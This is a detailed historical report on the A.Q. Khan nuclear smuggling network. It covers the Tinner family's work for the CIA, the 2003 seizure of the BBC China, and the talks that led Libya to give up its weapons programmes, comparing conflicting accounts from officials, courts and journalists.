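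Lubbers said the Dutch backed off at the CIA's request a second time in the mid-1980s, when he was prime minister. A Dutch court had convicted Khan of nuclear espionage in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. In 1985 his lawyers got the conviction overturned because he had never received a proper summons. Prosecutors could have brought the case again but did not. Lubbers said he had thought at the time that Washington had the final word.

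The second decision has more ordinary explanations. The prosecutors said in June 1986 that the events had happened too long ago, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a website on the history of Dutch nuclear power. They also had little chance of serving Khan a summons in Pakistan or recovering the documents he had taken there.

The Dutch justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, told parliament that no source available to him supported Lubbers's claim. The lower house, the Tweede Kamer, debated the claim in January 2006, and its record shows that members had little evidence. One member complained that Donner had ruled out American influence on the basis of the files and then, months later, disclosed that the criminal file was missing. Another trusted the serving ministers' memories over Lubbers's. A third understood from press reports that Lubbers had heard nothing from the CIA and so assumed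 he need not prosecute, which is a much weaker claim than that the CIA had asked him not to. Rediff reported that the US State Department declined to comment.

Laufer also reports that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan. But his chronology appeared about a month after the Lubbers interview and may repeat it. His dates, the late 1970s and early 1980s, also don't quite match Lubbers's. Lubbers's account of the first request is believable, because he held a relevant office and had no obvious need to raise the subject 30 years later. However, it is one politician's recollection, and it shifts much of the blame from his own government to the American one.

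The Dutch later had another chance to stop Khan. They had declared him unwelcome but let him visit at least three times on humanitarian grounds, and he also came secretly. In December 1988, the year after his first sale to Iran, they detained him and then deported him. He had no charges pending, so the police had little reason to keep him, and nothing suggests that they knew about the sale.

### Pakistan's value in the Afghan war

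The American government's treatment of Pakistan is a clearer case of another interest outweighing a warning, because the government had already acted on the warning. In April 1979, after learning of Khan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, it cut off economic and military aid. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Pakistan became too important to punish. According to Laufer, this ensured that no meaningful sanctions would follow, and the Reagan administration continued the policy.

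James Lawler, a former CIA officer who worked against the network, said in a 2025 interview (NDTV, *Ex CIA Spy Reveals How Nuclear Scientist Had Pak Generals*) that policymakers may have turned "a blind eye" because of Afghanistan. But he also blamed scarce resources and other crises, including conflicts in Latin America, and said that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons became a priority only in the 1990s.

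In the 1980s, Washington tolerated Pakistan's own bomb. No one has shown that any American official decided to let Khan supply Iran in return for Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. But the tolerance mattered to his later sales because it left his suppliers in business, and he needed them once he had something to sell.

### Missing the change from buyer to seller

"We were very slow," Lawler admitted about the exports. The CIA took Khan's work for Pakistan seriously but did not imagine he would start supplying other countries. Laufer likewise thinks Western intelligence completely missed the shift to exports when it began in the mid-1980s.

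Unlike the failure to heed Veerman, this one did not require anyone to reject a report. An analyst who already thought of Khan as Pakistan's buyer could see a large order for centrifuge parts and conclude that Pakistan was building more centrifuges. Khan ordered twice as many components as Pakistan needed, but only someone who knew how many it needed would have noticed the excess.

Lawler's explanation, that nobody imagined exports, works better for the 1980s than for the 1990s, though there were some hints of exports by the late 1980s. From 1987, Khan's laboratory published technical papers on centrifuge design, including details that the United States and Europe would normally have classified. Albright and Hinderstein think the papers may also have served as advertising. In the late 1980s, German intelligence looked into whether Pakistan was helping Iraq, and possibly Iran and North Korea.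 By the early 1990s, Western agencies suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge programme, but did little to stop it.

In 1995, two years before Libya received its first centrifuges, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found the memo about Khan's offer to Iraq. It should have been the most useful of these warnings because it described Khan as a seller and named Dubai as the route.

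The inspectors had good reasons to be careful. The Iraqis said they had asked for a sample and received nothing, so the inspectors had no goods to examine and could not rule out that the memo was a forgery, a middleman's boast or a trap. Still, that seems a poor reason to stop there, because an investigator who could not authenticate the memo could have asked what Khan's companies in Dubai were shipping, and to whom.

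In 1999 the Pakistani government published an advertisement setting out procedures for exporting nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges. This does not prove that it had approved Khan's secret sales, but by then people had good reason to consider that Pakistani centrifuges might go abroad.

### Khan loses his laboratory

In March 2001, Pakistan's leader, Pervez Musharraf, forced Khan to retire from the laboratory he had run for almost 25 years. Musharraf later admitted that Khan's suspected nuclear dealings were a critical factor in the decision. Khan turned down a post as an adviser and later received a ceremonial title.

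This was the most direct response before 2003, and it came from the government best placed to investigate Khan. But Musharraf did not arrest him or expose his customers. Most Pakistanis regarded Khan as a national hero, and a public inquiry might have raised awkward questions about what the army knew. Pakistan's interests probably mattered as much as any doubt about the evidence.

Khan's removal did not stop the sales to Libya. Tahir signed the contract with SCOPE that December, and Libya received the nuclear weapon design around the same time. Khan no longer controlled the laboratory's stores, but most of the new parts came from workshops outside Pakistan, run by businessmen whom Musharraf could not dismiss. As late as spring 2003, the US State Department announced sanctions on the laboratory over missile deals but said it had too little evidence to sanction it over nuclear ones.

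### The case for waiting, and what it cost

The argument for watching a network is that an early arrest warns the other members. Police who raided one workshop in 2001 might have learned little more than an address in Dubai, and the remaining members could have changed their front companies and found another workshop. An agency that waited could follow the goods to other suppliers and the customer, and collect enough evidence to confront the governments involved.

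The case of Henk Slebos, Khan's Dutch business partner, partly supports this argument. In 1985 a Dutch court sentenced him to 12 months in prison for illegal exports that helped Pakistan's nuclear programme. He went back to supplying Khan and was on trial again in January 2005. His second sentence was a year in prison, eight months of it suspended, and a €100,000 fine. Acting early against one supplier achieved little when the penalty was light and his customer was still buying, though a heavier sentence might have achieved more.

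According to Albright and Hinderstein, American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000, with the help of insiders. Lawler said no more than ten officers at CIA headquarters worked exclusively on the operation. He also described setting up companies that appeared to sell nuclear technology but supplied compromised equipment, so that a customer's machines would keep breaking. Such sabotage makes waiting less dangerous, but only for goods the agency can obtain.

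Meanwhile, the deliveries continued. After 2000, Libya received 1.87 tons of uranium in gas form and the weapon design, and SCOPE shipped its parts to Dubai. The public record does not show which of these deliveries the CIA knew about in time to stop.

Some of these deliveries were much easier to undo than others. Inspectors can remove centrifuge parts from a warehouse, but they can't be sure that nobody has copied a weapon design. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that Libya could have finished assembling a working plant in about four or five years if the network had survived, so those watching the network probably had some time.

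The delay did much more harm in Iran's case. The network sent Iran 500 P-1 centrifuges in the mid-1990s. These could have produced only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of material in a year, but Iran also gained the knowledge to build more centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein thought it unlikely that Iran could have developed centrifuge enrichment without the network's help.

The evidence that Khan was deliberately watched is also open to doubt, because most of it comes from former officials. It is more flattering to say they were following him than to say they missed what he was doing, and secrecy makes it hard to tell which is true. If Lubbers was right, the CIA asked for time to follow Khan in 1975 and again in the mid-1980s. But Khan made his first sale to Iran in 1987, and by Lawler's own account the agency was slow to realise that he had become a seller.

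## How did the Tinner family come to work for the CIA?

By late June 2003, three of Khan's suppliers, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, were working for the CIA. They are the best-documented members of the network to have changed sides before it was exposed. The CIA undoubtedly paid for their cooperation, but people who took part disagree about when it began, who approached whom and how much it achieved. The Swiss government destroyed most of the papers that might settle these questions. Parliament's oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, criticised that decision in *Fall Tinner* (2009).

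### A supplier with little to fear at home

Friedrich Tinner met Khan in the mid-1970s, when he was export manager at VAT, a vacuum-equipment firm in eastern Switzerland. The fullest press account of the affair, the Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *Christoph Blochers Geheimmission in Amerika* (2019), draws on interviews with participants and on the Swiss federal archives. According to a memo in the archives, the American embassy asked the Swiss government in March 1979 to stop Swiss firms from supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme. Other documents name VAT. The government did not comply, and it approved disputed exports to Pakistan despite serious doubts.

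The Americans also told the head of VAT how close Tinner was to Khan, and Tinner had to leave the firm. In 1982 he set up his own company in the next village and did more business with Pakistan than before. Khan stayed with the Tinners on visits to Switzerland and invited Friedrich and his wife to his daughter's wedding. European authorities repeatedly questioned Tinner's exports but never charged him, according to a New York Times article reproduced in The Velvet Rocket's *In Nuclear Net’s Undoing, a Web of Shadowy Deals* (2009).

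By the late 1990s, Tinner had worked in the trade for more than 20 years and had faced awkward questions but no punishment. An offer of leniency from the Swiss authorities would probably have meant little to him, because nobody in Switzerland was about to prosecute him. The Americans, however, had known his name since around 1980.

### Two accounts of the recruitment

In August 2008 the New York Times reported, in an article summarised by Dawn, that the CIA had recruited Urs in 2000 and that he eventually persuaded his father and brother to join him. The article's sources were current and former Bush administration officials. According to the version printed in The Tech (2008), a student newspaper in Massachusetts, several of them said the CIA had paid the family as much as $10 million over four years, some of it in a suitcase full of cash.

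At the trial in September 2012, Friedrich gave a different account. According to Albright and Rietz, he said that he alone made the first contact with the CIA. He told his sons later and expected them to take part, which they did. The family then signed a $1 million contract, dated 18 June 2003, with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company. Friedrich's answers gave the impression that the cooperation started only that year. Urs did not contradict him, but he generally avoided talking about the CIA.

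| | American officials, 2008 | Friedrich Tinner in court, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2000 | Apparently 2003 |
| First contact | The CIA recruited Urs | Friedrich made it himself |
| The rest of the family | Urs persuaded his father and brother | Friedrich told his sons and expected them to join |
| Payment | Up to $10 million over four years | $1 million, plus a daily rate, fees and payment for goods |
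| SCOPE's four shipments, December 2002 to August 2003 | All left while Urs was an informant | At least the first left before the contract |

Some evidence for the contract comes from outside the family. In 2008, four years before Friedrich spoke about it in court, a European intelligence official told the New York Times that a CIA front company had agreed to pay the smugglers $1 million for black-market secrets. OpEdNews quotes the passage.

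Three days after the date on the contract, CIA officers went to Marco's house in the village of Jenins. Accounts of what they did differ. According to the Swiss parliamentary report, as described in Swissinfo's *Swiss man secretly helped CIA in nuclear sting*, six agents approached Marco with what they said was a search warrant and got him to cooperate. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung, following a book by the American journalists Catherine Collins and Douglas Frantz, describes a burglary in which five agents entered the house just after midnight while a sixth kept watch and a second team kept Marco busy at a hotel in Liechtenstein. The agents in the house spent two hours copying his computers, and the CIA then used the material to pressure the family.

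The burglary is puzzling if the family had already agreed to work for the CIA. The agency may not have trusted its new informants to hand over everything, or perhaps only Friedrich had agreed by 18 June and Marco needed more persuading.

The two starting dates could both be right if Urs talked to the CIA on his own from 2000 and the rest of the family joined in 2003. In that case, Friedrich was wrong to say that he made the first contact, either because he did not know what his son was doing or because he was not telling the truth.

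Both sides had reasons to prefer their own date. The earlier date makes the CIA look as if it had the network under control for years. The later date suited the plea bargain, in which the family admitted to crimes up to June 2003. If Urs had been an informant since 2000, the court would have had to ask which of those crimes he committed with the CIA's knowledge.

Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court (Bundesstrafgericht) did not determine when the family's cooperation began. Its judgment, *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012), explains that the charges stop at 18 June 2003 because prosecutors assumed, in the Tinners' favour, that whatever the family did afterwards was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

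Some details in the judgment fit 2003 better. A financial expert who reviewed the family's accounts listed American money only among receipts after October 2002, although cash from a suitcase may never have been deposited in a bank. Urs also told German investigators that he learned the centrifuges were for Libya only when Tahir told him, shortly before the October 2003 seizure. If that is true, he could not have named the customer to the CIA in 2000. But he was a suspect when he said this and had good reason to say he had known little.

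The 2000 date comes mostly from anonymous officials. It fits Albright and Hinderstein's view that American intelligence had help from insiders by then, though those insiders may have been other people. An early relationship between Urs and the CIA is plausible, but there is solid evidence only for the family's cooperation from June 2003.

### What each date means for the deliveries to Libya

If the CIA recruited Urs in 2000, it had a source in the network at about the time Libya ordered its 10,000 centrifuges. From April 2002, Urs was buying the machines and metal for the Malaysian factory, and he would have been an American informant when he ordered aluminium tubes for P-1 rotors that June. All four of SCOPE's shipments left while he had this role, and components began to reach Libya in large quantities in December 2002, according to international inspectors' findings cited by the Bundesstrafgericht.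 In that case, the CIA must have let the parts through, had someone tamper with them, or had an informant who was withholding information.

Letting the crates through might have been a reasonable risk, because Libya could not assemble the new centrifuges without rotors, and none had arrived. Someone in Urs's position might have been able to tell the CIA how far the order was from completion. An agency without such a source would have had much less reason to stay calm as the same crates left Dubai.

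If the family began cooperating in June 2003, when Urs had already worked at SCOPE for 14 months, the CIA could not have learned about the earlier shipments from them, and it could not have let the previous winter's deliveries through to protect Urs as a source. The ship would then have been stopped less than four months after the contract, so the family's information would have produced results quickly.

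This second account leaves open how the CIA found out about Libya. In a statement he wrote in custody, Marco said he could have assumed from 1999 or 2000 that Tahir's orders involved sensitive nuclear goods, but that the Americans confirmed to him that the customer was Libya. Marco may have been protecting himself too. If he was telling the truth, the CIA already knew who the customer was when it recruited him, and it could have learned this from Urs, another informant or its own surveillance.

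### What they knew, and why they kept quiet

The judgment describes a narrower admission by the family than Albright and Rietz do. By agreeing to the indictment, Friedrich accepted that from May 1998, when Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, he had at least considered it possible that he was supporting a secret weapons programme. His sons accepted that the same was true of them from 1999. The indictment did not name the recipient, and none of the three ever admitted under questioning that he had known he was working for Libya.

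Tahir said all the suppliers knew about Libya. The documents don't show that the Tinners did, but they make it hard to believe that the family's purpose was innocent. Minutes of an October 1998 meeting between Khan, Tahir, Friedrich and Urs mention buying equipment that could make all the parts for 2,000 "machines" a year. Friedrich said he thought the work was for Pakistan. He conceded that the machines were probably centrifuges, but insisted that nobody had mentioned centrifuges at the meeting. In December 2000 he digitised a diagram of a plant with 5,832 centrifuges, designed to enrich uranium to 90 per cent, far above the level a power station needs.

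The family had doubts. Urs said he copied some of the documents Khan and Tahir gave him and asked his father's opinion of them, but got no answer. Marco wrote that his brother's shopping lists contained more and more curious items, and that he realised the family was more deeply involved than expected. From 2000, he wrote, he increasingly left such requests unanswered. None of them went to the authorities, in Switzerland or anywhere else. The judges at the trial asked why, and found their answers unconvincing.

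The judges showed some sympathy for Urs. His work had brought him close to the secret training of Libyan technicians, and they accepted that he could no longer leave without risking serious harm to himself. They do not say what he had to fear, but he depended on Tahir for his work in Dubai and Malaysia. That left him more exposed than Geiges, the engineer in South Africa, who was near retirement and had worried about his job and pension.

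### Fear and money

According to Albright and Rietz, the judges thought the family cooperated mainly because they were afraid of what would happen if they refused the Americans, and because they wanted money at a time when Tahir was not paying them properly.

The financial evidence supports the second reason. The expert dated Tahir's payments from 1996 to October 2002, so the last listed payment came eight months before the contract with Big Black River. The family had also made specialised valves for the network but could not collect the money for them. The network had ordered 1,500 at up to 2,000 francs each, so the order was worth up to 3 million francs. The CIA agreed to buy valves that the family could no longer sell to Khan's people. Marco complained in court that the CIA had not paid for them in full.

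A bank had also begun to ask questions. In January 2003, five months before the contract, Marco forged two orders to explain money that had already arrived in his account. The bank accepted them and did nothing further. The judges treated this only as a forgery, and nobody has shown that it influenced the decision to cooperate. But the family was by then short of payments from its main customer and had to invent reasons for the ones it had received.

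Fear is harder to document as a motive. The files from Marco's computers would have given the CIA a powerful threat, because they included Khan's correspondence with the whole family. But if the contract dates from 18 June, the CIA did not yet have them. It may have had other evidence, or the files may explain why the family kept cooperating rather than why it started. The judges also had to rely on inference, because the Tinners refused to describe the cooperation in detail and the official records of it were gone.

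The judges refused to give the Tinners lighter sentences for their CIA work. Swiss law requires a lighter sentence for active repentance, but only if the offender acted voluntarily and unselfishly, and the judges did not think the Tinners had. Their second objection would have applied even to an informant with better motives. Working for a foreign intelligence service was itself a crime under Swiss law, they said, and the family should have reported the matter to the Swiss authorities instead.

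### Who paid more

The judges presented evidence that the Tinners received 25.6 million Swiss francs, 22.5 million of it from Tahir, which leaves about 3.1 million from everyone else. (The investigators' final report gave a lower figure for Tahir's payments, nearly 18 million.) The 3.1 million includes 800,000 francs that Big Black River paid in December 2003 and January 2004. It probably also includes the original $1 million, because the expert found two cash deposits totalling more than 1.5 million francs that he could not trace with certainty, and the judges thought the timing suggested that the money came from the Americans.

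Even if the CIA supplied every franc that did not come from Tahir, the total would be only about $2.4 million at the mid-2003 exchange rate, or about a quarter of the $10 million reported in 2008. Several things could explain the gap. The officials, who said "as much as" $10 million, may have included the costs of the operation, or they may have been wrong. Some of the cash may never have reached a bank. The judges suspected the family of having hidden funds but got no help from the United States in tracing the money.

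Tahir's payments were not all profit. The family passed on nearly 9.3 million francs to its own suppliers and kept roughly 13 million. On the court's figures, the CIA paid the Tinners perhaps a quarter of that. On the newspaper's upper figure, about 13 million francs, it paid them roughly as much as they had kept from Tahir. This makes it difficult to say how much the CIA had to pay for a supplier's betrayal. The lower figure would be easier to understand if Tahir had stopped paying, because the family would then have been comparing the CIA's offer with unpaid bills.

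### What the family gave in return

Urs has claimed credit for the tip that led to the ship. In a Swiss television documentary in January 2009, he said he had told American intelligence about a delivery of centrifuge parts for Libya, according to an Associated Press report quoted in *Tinner Talks* (Lewis 2009). He was well placed to know about it, having spent 18 months at the factory that made the parts.

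Others had made similar claims before him. Arms Control Wonk's *Urs Tinner* (2006), by Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist in nuclear weapons policy, collects the early reports. In March 2005 the German magazine Focus reported that investigators had found papers among Urs's files that, according to an insider, made sense only if he had written them for an intelligence service. In 2006 the journalist Ron Suskind wrote that the CIA had turned Urs, and that George Tenet, its director, briefed President Bush on the coming shipment. In Suskind's version, Urs was following the same plan when he left Malaysia with the factory's hard disk, which the Malaysian police had taken as an attempt to cover his tracks. Lewis thought Suskind had broadly confirmed the German reports but complained about his "appalling lack of citation".

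The American government privately backed the story. In July 2006 the attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, told the Swiss justice minister, Christoph Blocher, that the Tinners had been valuable informants for the CIA and for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung adds that Urs's information had been decisive in stopping Libya's programme. But Gonzales was asking Blocher to drop the case against the family. The CIA would not discuss the Tinners publicly. In 2008 its spokesman told the news agency AFP only that breaking up the network had been a very significant success, according to Space War's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs*.

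The tip is therefore likely but not proven. Urs was still under investigation when he went on television, and the American officials were defending their own operation. The papers Focus described are better evidence, because German investigators had no obvious interest in making Urs look like a spy. But the papers show at most that he was reporting to someone, not what he reported.

There is less doubt that the CIA obtained documents. The files that the Swiss later seized and destroyed filled more than 80 computer drives and included designs for nuclear weapons as well as centrifuges. If the burglary happened as Collins and Frantz describe it, the CIA copied many of these files without permission. Copying them would not count as turning anyone, even though Marco was cooperating within days. The parliamentary committee could not say what the agents had found in the house.

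The claim about tampered equipment is the weakest. Urs said in the documentary that he had sabotaged parts intended for secret enrichment programmes, without naming a country. The New York Times reported that the family had helped to pass faulty equipment to Libya and Iran. Focus had earlier reported that vacuum pumps sold to American national laboratories in 2000 ended up in both countries, possibly with the Tinners' help. Their involvement, if confirmed, would be evidence that the CIA recruited them early, but ISIS said in *Eli Lake’s New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources* that it did not know whether they were involved. It added that the Tinners' role had been important but that people had often exaggerated it, "often with their encouragement", to help them avoid prosecution.

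The Bundesstrafgericht found that the Tinners had agreed to work with the Americans and had carried on much as before, now as informants. Because the files were gone, it too was unable to determine whether the family had helped to expose Libya's efforts or to obstruct them.

### The CIA's own companies

The CIA had another way into the network besides the Tinners. James Lawler, a former CIA officer, has said that he took charge of operations against nuclear trafficking in Europe in the mid-1990s and later got authority to penetrate and sabotage the networks that bought the equipment. His team set up companies that looked like ordinary suppliers and waited for customers, he said in an interview reported in The Tribune's *I'm going to kill that son of a b\*\*ch*. He had concluded from studying earlier covert operations that to defeat proliferators "you need to become a proliferator".

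Big Black River was also a front company, but the CIA used it to hide payments to people who knew they were working for the agency. Lawler's companies, by contrast, hid the CIA's involvement from their own customers. A buyer who asked one of them for a price revealed what he wanted, how many he needed and where to send them. Intelligence gained this way counts as outside detection because the buyer did not knowingly inform on anyone.

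Such a company presumably saw only the orders that came to it. Khan's most important suppliers had known him for decades, and a newcomer would have struggled to win the trust that Friedrich Tinner had. Lawler nevertheless says the method let the CIA enter the network and map it from within. He has not named the companies or said which of Khan's people dealt with them, so there is no way to check how far into the network they got. He also says that other parts of American intelligence dealt with North Korea, where access was much harder. To reach Khan's network, the CIA could open a business in Europe and wait for his buyers, or arrange to meet a Swiss engineer in a hotel.

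Tenet offered even less detail. In a speech at Georgetown University, he credited the seizure to "operational daring" that had penetrated the network. Lewis and Suskind took him to mean the recruitment of Urs, but the phrase could also describe a burglary in Jenins or a false supplier. Lawler says Tenet had "absolutely incontrovertible evidence" when he told Pakistan's president that Khan was selling nuclear secrets to Libya. Neither Tenet nor Lawler has said how much of that evidence came from the Tinners.

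## What did the BBC China seizure and Libya's confession each reveal?

The seizure of the BBC China proved that Libya was buying centrifuge parts and pointed investigators to one Malaysian factory. Libya's confession eleven weeks later exposed nearly all of its nuclear programme and helped inspectors trace suppliers in 13 countries. American and British officials used the seizure to press Libya to confess, but they had already been talking to Libya about its weapons for half a year, so the seizure cannot be the only reason it confessed.

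### Six months of talks

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had been trying to improve relations with the West since the early 1990s. Sanctions had isolated his country after the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The American journalist Judith Miller, who later interviewed officials in Tripoli, London and Washington, wrote that the British prime minister, Tony Blair, sent Gaddafi a letter in October 2002 proposing talks about Libya's unconventional weapons, and that Gaddafi agreed within weeks.

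In early March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his head of foreign intelligence, Musa Kusa, told the British that Gaddafi wanted to "clear the air" about those weapons. They asked the British to bring in the Americans.

*Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), an article in the CIA's journal, gives the fullest account of the talks. Tobey interviewed nine former senior officials but relied heavily on the memoir of George Tenet, the CIA's director. He also worked for President Bush's National Security Council during the case, according to the publisher of another version, *Intelligence and Policy Community Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2018). His account therefore mostly gives the view of people who had reason to be proud of the outcome.

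Bush and Blair decided in late March to test the offer through their intelligence services. Stephen Kappes, a senior officer in the CIA's clandestine service, led the American side. At a meeting in Europe in mid-April, Kusa admitted that Libya had broken almost every arms control treaty it had signed. He suggested that Libya would give up its secret programmes, but he wanted a gesture of good faith first and said nothing about verification. Kappes refused to offer anything until Libya accepted verification. Further meetings in May and August ended the same way.

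In early September, Gaddafi met Kappes in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. He raged against the United States and Britain for almost 15 minutes, as Kappes had been warned he would, and then said that he wanted to "clean the file". The idea of inspections angered him again. He agreed that experts might make "visits", but nobody set a date for them.

A senior official told Miller that Libya had still not acknowledged having any banned weapons and that the talks had stalled. This seems to conflict with Kusa's admission in April, but Kusa had made only a general remark, in private, about broken treaties. He had not told the Americans what weapons Libya had or where it kept them. Libya apparently hoped to improve its relations with the West without fully accounting for its weapons.

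### The ship

Western intelligence had known since 2000 at the latest that Libya was one of Khan's customers, according to *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of a report by a US presidential commission on intelligence. The early date supports Marco Tinner's statement that the Americans told him who the customer was. The commission did not identify the source.

In late September 2003, American and British intelligence learned that the BBC China was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003). Urs Tinner later claimed to have supplied the tip. Miller writes that the Americans had been tracking the ship for nearly a year. They had more likely been tracking the supply route, because the parts on board would have left Malaysia no earlier than December 2002.

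Stopping the ship would warn Khan, so Bush and Tenet approached Pakistan first. On 25 September, in a New York hotel room, Tenet showed President Musharraf drawings that should have been in a vault in Islamabad and told him that Khan was selling Pakistan's secrets.

The ship belonged to a German company. Germany's government and the company helped the Americans divert it to Taranto, in southern Italy, and a US Navy ship escorted it there, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. Tobey says Germany consented as the owners' home country and Italy as the country where the inspection took place. He says the ship was in Taranto on 3 October, and the Malaysian police date the search to 4 October.

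The authorities removed five 40-foot containers, which the ship's papers described as holding "used machine parts". The police list nine types of aluminium component from these containers, packed in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. These total 25,442 pieces, or about 2.5 per cent of the million parts Libya's plant needed. The police introduce the list as "several items", so it may not be complete.

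That percentage understates how useful the shipment was. The list includes 2,208 each of casings, molecular pumps and crash rings. If each centrifuge took one of each, the containers held enough of these parts for more than a fifth of the 10,000 machines. But the list includes none of the rotors that Libya still lacked.

American officials told reporters the cargo was worth tens of millions of dollars, but SCOPE's whole contract was worth only about $3.4 million. The officials may have been using the price Libya paid the network, or they may have been exaggerating.

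The search mainly confirmed what the few people who already knew about the trade had heard, but it also gave them physical evidence they could show to others. The boxes led the CIA and MI6 to approach the Malaysian police in November, and the two agencies could now confront Libya with the parts.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In May 2003, Bush had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a voluntary arrangement among countries to stop shipments of unconventional weapons and the materials for them. Germany and Italy were members. Bush's officials repeatedly credited the initiative with the seizure. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said in February 2004 that it had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment.

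Others who knew about the operation disagreed. In *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, Boese reports that John Wolf, then the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, called the operation "separate" from the initiative and said it grew out of earlier efforts to track Khan's network. A foreign official told Boese much the same. Tenet wrote in his memoir that the initiative had almost nothing to do with catching the ship. By May 2005 Rice had softened her claim, saying only that the initiative had provided a framework for action.

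Kappes, who was closer to the operation than Rice, takes the opposite view. According to Tobey, Kappes called the initiative "the reason they were able to put that ship into harbor". Tobey thinks the authorities would almost certainly have stopped the ship anyway, but that the initiative made it easier because Germany and Italy had already committed to its principles.

Tobey's view is the most plausible. The initiative gave no country any new legal power, as Boese points out, and Germany had stopped such shipments before it existed. It may have sped up agreement, which matters when a ship is already at sea, but it provided no way to know which ship to stop. Both governments whose consent the Americans needed were also allies. A ship whose owners lived in a less friendly country would have been a harder test of the initiative.

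### What got past the search

The seizure did not stop all of the network's shipments. Tahir told the Malaysian police that the same ship was carrying aluminium castings and a dynamo from the Turkish supplier Gunas Jireh for Workshop 1001, and that nobody stopped them. Tahir said that about two weeks later he sent Libya electrical cabinets and voltage regulators from the other Turkish supplier, Selim Alguadis, through Dubai. These arrived without trouble. Tahir may not have known about the search by then, because the American government did not discuss it publicly until the end of December.

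The police, who were defending SCOPE, suggested that it was odd to seize Malaysian goods and let Turkish ones through. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries keep their nuclear promises, provided independent evidence that the search missed something. It reported in a footnote to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), issued in May, that a container of P-2 components had reached Libya that March after escaping the attention of the authorities who seized the ship. Libya told the IAEA about the container, and it left the country again.

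Arms Control Today's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya* reports that this container was on the BBC China itself. The Mail & Guardian reported that the ship sailed on to Libya with the container still on board. In a Reuters story carried by Business Recorder, an expert familiar with the investigation said the parts came from Turkey through Dubai.

This could be the consignment from Jireh that Tahir described, since both came from Turkey, apparently on the same ship. But Tahir said Jireh's goods were for the workshop, and the police wrote in February 2004 as if those goods had already arrived. The March date is also strange, because a ship can sail from Taranto to Libya in a few days. The container must have spent months somewhere else. At least two consignments got through, and perhaps three.

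One possible reason is that the searchers knew only about SCOPE's boxes. Their information could have come from Urs Tinner, who had worked at the factory and might not have known what the Turkish suppliers were sending. It could equally have come from the papers for SCOPE's shipment, if the Americans had intercepted them.

Two cooperative governments had good intelligence and the whole ship in port, but whatever the reason, their search apparently left a container of centrifuge parts on board. The container came to light because Libya, the customer, reported it.

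### From the seizure to the announcement

On 7 October a British intelligence officer told the Libyans about the seizure and presented evidence that Libya had an enrichment programme, according to Tobey. (Miller says the officer was American.) The Libyans replied that people who knew nothing about the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began.

This may have been partly true. Libya had placed the order in 2000, and Miller found that the programme was so compartmentalised that even people at its sites often did not know about it. Saif and Kusa may not have known that a ship was on its way. But SCOPE's last shipment left Malaysia in August 2003, five months after Libya approached Britain, and someone in Tripoli who had the authority to cancel the order had not done so.

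Libya now agreed to a date for the visit it had been putting off. A team of 15 American and British experts arrived on 19 October and stayed for ten days. No one had told their hosts who the visitors were or who had authorized the visit, and some of the hosts seemed to suspect that Gaddafi was testing their loyalty. When the visitors packed their bags and threatened to leave, the Libyans grudgingly made a few concessions. When the Libyans showed them one type of Scud missile, the visitors asked where the longer-range ones were, as though they already knew about them. They left sure that Libya was still hiding a lot, especially about its nuclear work.

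In late November, Kappes and his British counterpart confronted the Libyans with more evidence. According to Miller, it included a compact disc with a recording of a long conversation on 28 February 2002, in which Khan discussed Libya's nuclear weapons programme with its head, Ma'atouq Mohamed Ma'atouq. After the seizure, Libya could still have claimed, as Iran did, that its centrifuges were for nuclear power, but the recording made that claim very hard to defend.

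Miller heard about the disc from Saif and other Libyan officials, and hers is the only account of it. It is believable because Tobey also says the Libyans saw new evidence at that time, and Tahir told the Malaysian police that Ma'atouq led the Libyan side in several meetings with Khan in Dubai and Casablanca between about 1998 and 2002. It is less clear how the agencies got the recording. Miller describes it once as an intercepted conversation and once as an intercepted disc, so the agencies may have bugged the conversation themselves or obtained someone else's recording.

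The second visit, from 1 to 12 December, went much better. Libya admitted that it had a nuclear weapons programme, had bought uranium hexafluoride (the compound that centrifuges enrich in gas form), and had received weapon designs from Khan. It also admitted to having about 25 tons of mustard agent, a chemical weapon. The experts visited sites that American intelligence had not known about. Tenet thought the Libyans had realised that once they started talking they had to finish, because the other side already knew so much.

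The Libyans still did not want to confess in public. At a meeting in London on 16 December, they tried to begin with the lifting of sanctions and produced a draft statement that did not mention any banned weapons. The negotiators took six hours to agree on what Libya would say about each type of weapon. Blair telephoned Gaddafi two days later to insist on a clear statement, and Britain and the United States rejected two more drafts. On 19 December Libya's foreign minister read out an acceptable text, and Gaddafi endorsed it in writing.

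The IAEA had played no part in this. Libya briefed the agency's director general on 20 December, the day after the announcement. Libya had been hiding nuclear work from IAEA inspectors since the early 1980s.

### What Libya handed over

In January 2004 an American military aircraft took away the most sensitive items, including about two tons of uranium hexafluoride, key centrifuge parts and guidance equipment for long-range Scud missiles. A ship collected the bulkier goods in March, including the remaining parts for thousands of centrifuges, machines for shaping metal tubes, and 38 tons of maraging steel, the high-strength steel used for P-2 rotors. Libya may therefore have been preparing to make the rotors that the network had failed to deliver.

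Inspectors found the P-2 parts still boxed and unopened. That supported Libya's claim that it had not begun to assemble the new machines.

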